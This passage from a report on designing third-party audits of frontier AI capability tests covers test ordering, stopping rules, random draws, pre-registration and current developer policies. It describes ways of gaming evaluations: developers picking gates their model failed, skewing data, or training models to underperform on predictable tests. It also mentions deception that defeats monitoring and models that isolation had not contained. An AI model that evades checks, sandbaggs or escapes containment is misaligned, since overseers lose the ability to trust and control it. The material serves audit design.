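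The auditors' access to the model affects the order of the tests. A test that needs a version of the model without refusal training can't start until the developer supplies one, so the handover belongs on the graph as a prerequisite. Deeper access can also lower a test's cost. For example, auditors who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can get less variable estimates, and so may need fewer trials.

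The developer also holds most of the evidence about trigger probabilities, such as its own test results and details of the training data. It controls the model version too, and if it replaces the version partway through the suite, the early and later results come from different models. The auditor should record the version and settings for every test and agree in advance which tests to repeat after a change.

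An adaptive order can reveal results to the developer. If auditors ask for the uplift trial's materials only when a screening test flags the model, the developer learns from the request that the screen was positive. Auditors can avoid this by requesting the materials for every possible test on the first day. Brundage and colleagues also recommend secure test environments that the developer can't watch or influence, and a commitment from the developer not to keep the test questions or train on them without the auditors' consent.

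### How a developer can gain from the order

A developer can game the order by proposing a gate that its model will fail. Suppose five screening tests could serve as the gate to the uplift trial, each misses 10% of capable models, and their errors are independent. An auditor who picks one without knowing the results misses 10% of capable models, but a developer that has privately run all five can propose one that its model failed. Since 41% of capable models fail at least one test (1 − 0.9⁵), the gate's real miss rate could be about four times the published rate.

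A developer can also choose a poor gate in good faith. For example, the published protocol questions would have been a poor gate for GPT-6 Astra. The auditor should therefore choose the gate and ask for the results of every screen the developer has already run.

Under an OR rule, a developer can also benefit from an early trigger that requires no new safeguards. If it already has strict cyber safeguards from an earlier model, a trigger on the cyber range (B) changes little for it. But if testing ends at the first trigger, it may stop at B, before the uplift trial (D), whose result could have required new biology safeguards. To prevent this, the auditor can ignore triggers for safeguards that are already in place when deciding whether to stop.

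Data for the joint model are harder to check. In the strong/weak model, D has a 40% chance of triggering for strong models and 20% for weak ones, which gives it a 23% chance after tests A, B and C have not triggered. Suppose the developer supplies results from past models that change the 40% and 20% to 58% and 2%. D's average is still 30%, so checking that average would not reveal a problem. But D's chance of triggering after A, B and C have not falls to 11%, and an auditor who skips any test below 15% would drop it.

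The auditor can ask for results from every past model, with a reason for any that are missing, and recalculate the order as if the test results were uncorrelated. A simple rule gives more protection: the developer's data may move a test earlier in the order but may not cancel it.

The developer can also use the deadline to keep a test from running. Suppose one team has 20 days, and A, B, C and D take 1, 5, 6 and 15 days. If the team runs the uplift trial (D) first and then A, it has four days left, which is too few for either the cyber range (B) or the research tasks (C). A developer that expects a cyber trigger would gain from this plan, and could defend it by saying the longest test should start first. Running A, B and C first gives three results in 12 days.

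Bova and colleagues describe how people working to a tight deadline may dismiss a warning as a false positive, then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. This is harder to do if the auditor has already written a rule for confirming warnings. For example, the rule could allow one repeat of the test with new tasks and require the stricter safeguards until the result arrives.

### Stopping at the first trigger or finishing the suite

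In the strong/weak model, the order A, B, C, D costs 52 units on average if evaluators stop at the first trigger and 86 if they always finish.

Much of that saving comes from skipping the uplift trial for the models most likely to trigger it. Evaluators who stop early never run the trial for 47.5% of models. Most of these models are strong, so 38% of them would have triggered the trial, compared with 23% of the models that reach it. Overall, 59% of the models that would trigger the trial never undergo it.

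The trial is therefore better value after a model has triggered another test than after a series of negative results. Finding each biology trigger costs 160 units among models that have already triggered another test and 259 among those that haven't. The ratio rule doesn't account for this difference because it assigns no value to anything learned after the decision.

Whether that matters depends on what the decision covers. If a trigger means that the developer won't release the model at all, the remaining results can wait until the developer reconsiders release. If a trigger only means stricter cyber safeguards, the developer could release the model without measuring its biology capability. When cyberattack, research and biology have separate safeguards, evaluators need a result for each and can skip almost nothing. The only saving left is skipping B when A has already triggered, which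 is worth 0.5 units out of 86.

Finishing the suite doesn't have to delay the safeguards, because the developer can apply them on the day of the first trigger while testing continues. The case for stopping is stronger when a remaining test is hazardous or the evaluators need the time for another model.

### A mandatory core, an adaptive remainder and random tests

An auditor can combine the two approaches by dividing the suite into three parts. The first is a mandatory core, which the auditor runs whatever the results and which should include at least one test from each domain. The second is the adaptive remainder, which the auditor then orders using the conditional ratio rule or an exact calculation. The third is a few tests drawn at random, so that they are not selected by the ordering rule or the developer.

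For the invented suite, the core could be A, B, C and the 4-unit screening test for biology. The evaluators run the uplift trial for every model that the screen flags and for a random quarter of the rest. The expected cost is

26 + 4 + 0.48 × 60 + 0.25 × 0.52 × 60 = 66.6

| Plan | Expected cost | Models that would trigger the uplift trial but never get one |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first trigger | 52.0 | 17.8% |
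| Core, screen and random trials | 66.6 | 2.25% |
| Every test | 86.0 | 0% |

The mixed plan costs 14.6 units more than stopping at the first trigger and removes nearly 90% of the gap in biology. These figures depend on the screen missing only 10% of capable models, which a real auditor would have trouble establishing.

The random tests make it harder for a developer to prepare. Suppose there are twelve optional tests, and the developer has trained its model to do badly on nine of them. If the auditor predictably runs three of those nine, the model will do badly on all three. A random draw of three includes at least one of the other tests 62% of the time. The auditor should make the draw after the developer has handed over the final version. Random tests also provide data on correlation that isn't skewed by choosing tests based on earlier results.

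The main objection is that a test chosen at random will usually have a worse ratio than one chosen by the ordering rule, and will take up time that evaluators may not have. How serious this is depends on the type of test. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that even the lightest audit in their proposal would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At an average of $10 per run, the figure from the cyber runs that AISI and Irregular studied, 300 extra runs would cost $3,000, or at most 1% of that estimate. An uplift trial chosen at random is a much bigger commitment. Its organisers need time to recruit participants, so the auditor would have to make the draw early and keep the result secret from the developer.

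A mandatory core also takes time. With one team, A, B and C take 12 days, so the uplift trial would fit into a 20-day window only if another team ran it in parallel. In a three-day window, only A of the four tests would fit, so an audit that made the others mandatory would break its own rules. The core should therefore be small enough to finish within the access period the auditor has secured. If it isn't, the auditor should negotiate for more time before testing starts.

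A core that never changes becomes predictable, and developers may end up training their models on similar tasks. The auditor can replace some of the tasks each time and keep the rest for comparison with earlier models.

### What to fix in advance and what to report

Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, a scientific practice in which researchers record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they know the results. They also want auditors to be able to change the scope when they discover something unexpected. An ordered suite can satisfy both recommendations if, instead of a complete list of tests, the auditor registers the rule for choosing the next one.

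| Item | Before the first test | In the final report |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Policy version, trigger levels, treatment of refusals, how results combine | The results that settled the decision |
| Order | The core, the rule for later tests, the method for the random draw | The order in which tests ran, with dates |
| Stopping rules | When sampling ends within a test and when the whole suite ends | Why each test ended |
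| Probabilities | Trigger probabilities, the joint model, who supplied the data | The same figures beside the results |
| Tests not run | Acceptable reasons for leaving out a test | The reason for each, and the remaining chance of a trigger |
| Changes | Who may approve them | Each change, who asked for it, and which results were known by then |

Publishing the whole plan beforehand would help the developer prepare for it, so the auditor can instead deposit a dated copy with a third party and release it with the report. If the auditor wants to choose tests adaptively and attach an error rate to the conclusion, the statistical method must also account for the adaptive selection, as the betting method from Zhou and colleagues does.

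A report needs to include the reason a test was not run, because the chance that the test would have triggered depends on that reason. In the invented suite, the uplift trial's chance of triggering is 5.8% if the biology screen didn't flag the model, 23% if access ended after A, B and C without a trigger, and 38% if testing stopped because one of those three had triggered.

A test may also be missing because the developer refused access. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse inferences when a company refuses without good reason, as financial auditors already do. They also recommend that every audit report list what the auditor excluded and why, such as a lack of resources or a denial of access. The plan can specify in advance how an unjustified refusal affects the decision. Under an OR rule, for example, it could count as a trigger.

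Changes during testing are sometimes improvements. In a history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its 2024 autonomy tests differed from the placeholder tasks the policy specified. The company thought the new tests gave stronger evidence, but the policy was ambiguous and may have required it to update the text first. In the same review, Anthropic found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts. An outsider could not judge either change without knowing the original plan.

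### What current policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include the capability and alignment evaluations for every model it covers, and their results. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy sets deadlines and required contents for these documents, but it doesn't set an order for the tests or divide them into stages.

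Anthropic says it leaves the tests open because it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It relies instead on a reasoned argument about risk. This lets the company drop tests that have become too easy and add better ones. But an auditor then has no published decision rule for calculating an order, and has to agree on a rule with the company first.

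The policy's outside checks focus on documents. The policy requires full external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review. The reviewers judge whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The rules for Risk Reports don't set a test order, so that check can't establish whether Anthropic followed one.

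An auditor who fixes a date for every test could cause rushed work. The first version of Anthropic's policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late because its teams were still improving their elicitation, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushing.

Anthropic stopped waiting for tests to settle whether its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research. By February 2026 it found this increasingly difficult to rule out, and the assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. When a safeguard takes less work than the tests that would show whether it is necessary, adopting it straight away is a sensible alternative to testing.

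OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) explained in a separate document how its practices meet Californian and European rules, and said the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting the framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023.

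In practice, OpenAI tested Astra's cyber capability in stages, with a provisional decision about internal controls after the first.

Later changes affect the cost of tests more than their order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, because isolation alone had not contained its most capable models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. If the same overhead applied to a test whose total cost of 18 units includes 6 for compute, the total would rise to 19.2, which would rarely change the test's place in the order.

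An audit plan should name the version of the policy it applies, because the policy can change during testing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The 26 May version revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, so any auditors halfway through a biology suite would have needed to know which threshold applied.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access, information and time for outside evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't specify when each is necessary. They propose three levels of access. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability would justify partial access to the model's internal workings. They suggest full access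 for cases such as a step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results. An auditor could build these levels into an adaptive plan by agreeing with the developer that if the model nearly succeeds at an early test, the auditor will get deeper access for the next one.

### AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how far to trust an audit's conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much the auditor checked directly and how much they accepted without checking.

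| Level | Typical length | Access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas not sampled, long-running concealment | About $1 million or more |
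| 3: high | Several years | All models and their workings, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections at short notice, several independent teams | Completely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and the paper's earliest dates are early 2027 for level 3 and late 2027 for level 4.

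At level 1, auditors mostly accept what the company tells them, so they would find it hard to tell if the company chose a gate when it already knew the results. They should rely on a core they chose themselves. Level 2 auditors can reproduce a sample of the company's own tests and examine its logs and decision records, which could let them check the order in which the company ran its tests and whether it reported only the favourable results. They could also count the company's completed tests towards the suite and repeat a random selection, which would cost much less than starting again.

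The levels are a proposal, and the paper's detection claims are the judgement of the people who wrote it, several of whom work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from greater demand for audits. Still, the paper makes only modest claims for the lower levels. A clean level 1 result means only that a few weeks of standard tests found nothing.

### Which tests to build first

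An auditor can only put tests in order if they already exist. Bova and colleagues use their model of detection rates to study how a testing programme should split its budget between tests near the danger level current AI systems have reached and tests for more severe dangers.

They assume that danger can be measured on a single scale, that tests give no false positives, and that any test aimed above an AI model's true level automatically fails. They estimate the model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

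One set of examples puts the threshold at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. If sensitivity is 0.5 throughout, the tests never detect the crossing in 8% of cases, even after models reach level 10. If nobody has built good tests for dangers above 6, and sensitivity there falls to 0.1, the chance of never detecting the crossing rises to 41%. If the tests are instead weak below 6 and good above it, the chance is 12%, but evaluators detect the crossing later and see little of the rise towards the threshold. They may therefore have no safeguards ready when they detect it.

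Bova and colleagues advise testing programmes to split a fixed budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Tests near the frontier show how fast capabilities are growing, which helps a planner estimate trigger probabilities for the next model. Tests for more severe dangers limit how long a crossing can go undetected. A programme that starts late has to build the same tests in less time and with less information about the trend.

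When results suggest slow and steady growth, they recommend building new tests near the threshold and recording beforehand what result to expect from each if the current estimate is right and if it is too low. An auditor could put such tests in the core, since their results would be informative whether or not they gave a trigger.

Bova and colleagues concede that their model's assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Their simulations also assume that results stay the same from one AI model to the next and that new tests are independent of old ones. Correlated capabilities and shared elicitation errors would violate that independence. Their model omits prerequisites and test costs that depend on earlier results, so it can help decide which tests to build but not the order in which to run them.
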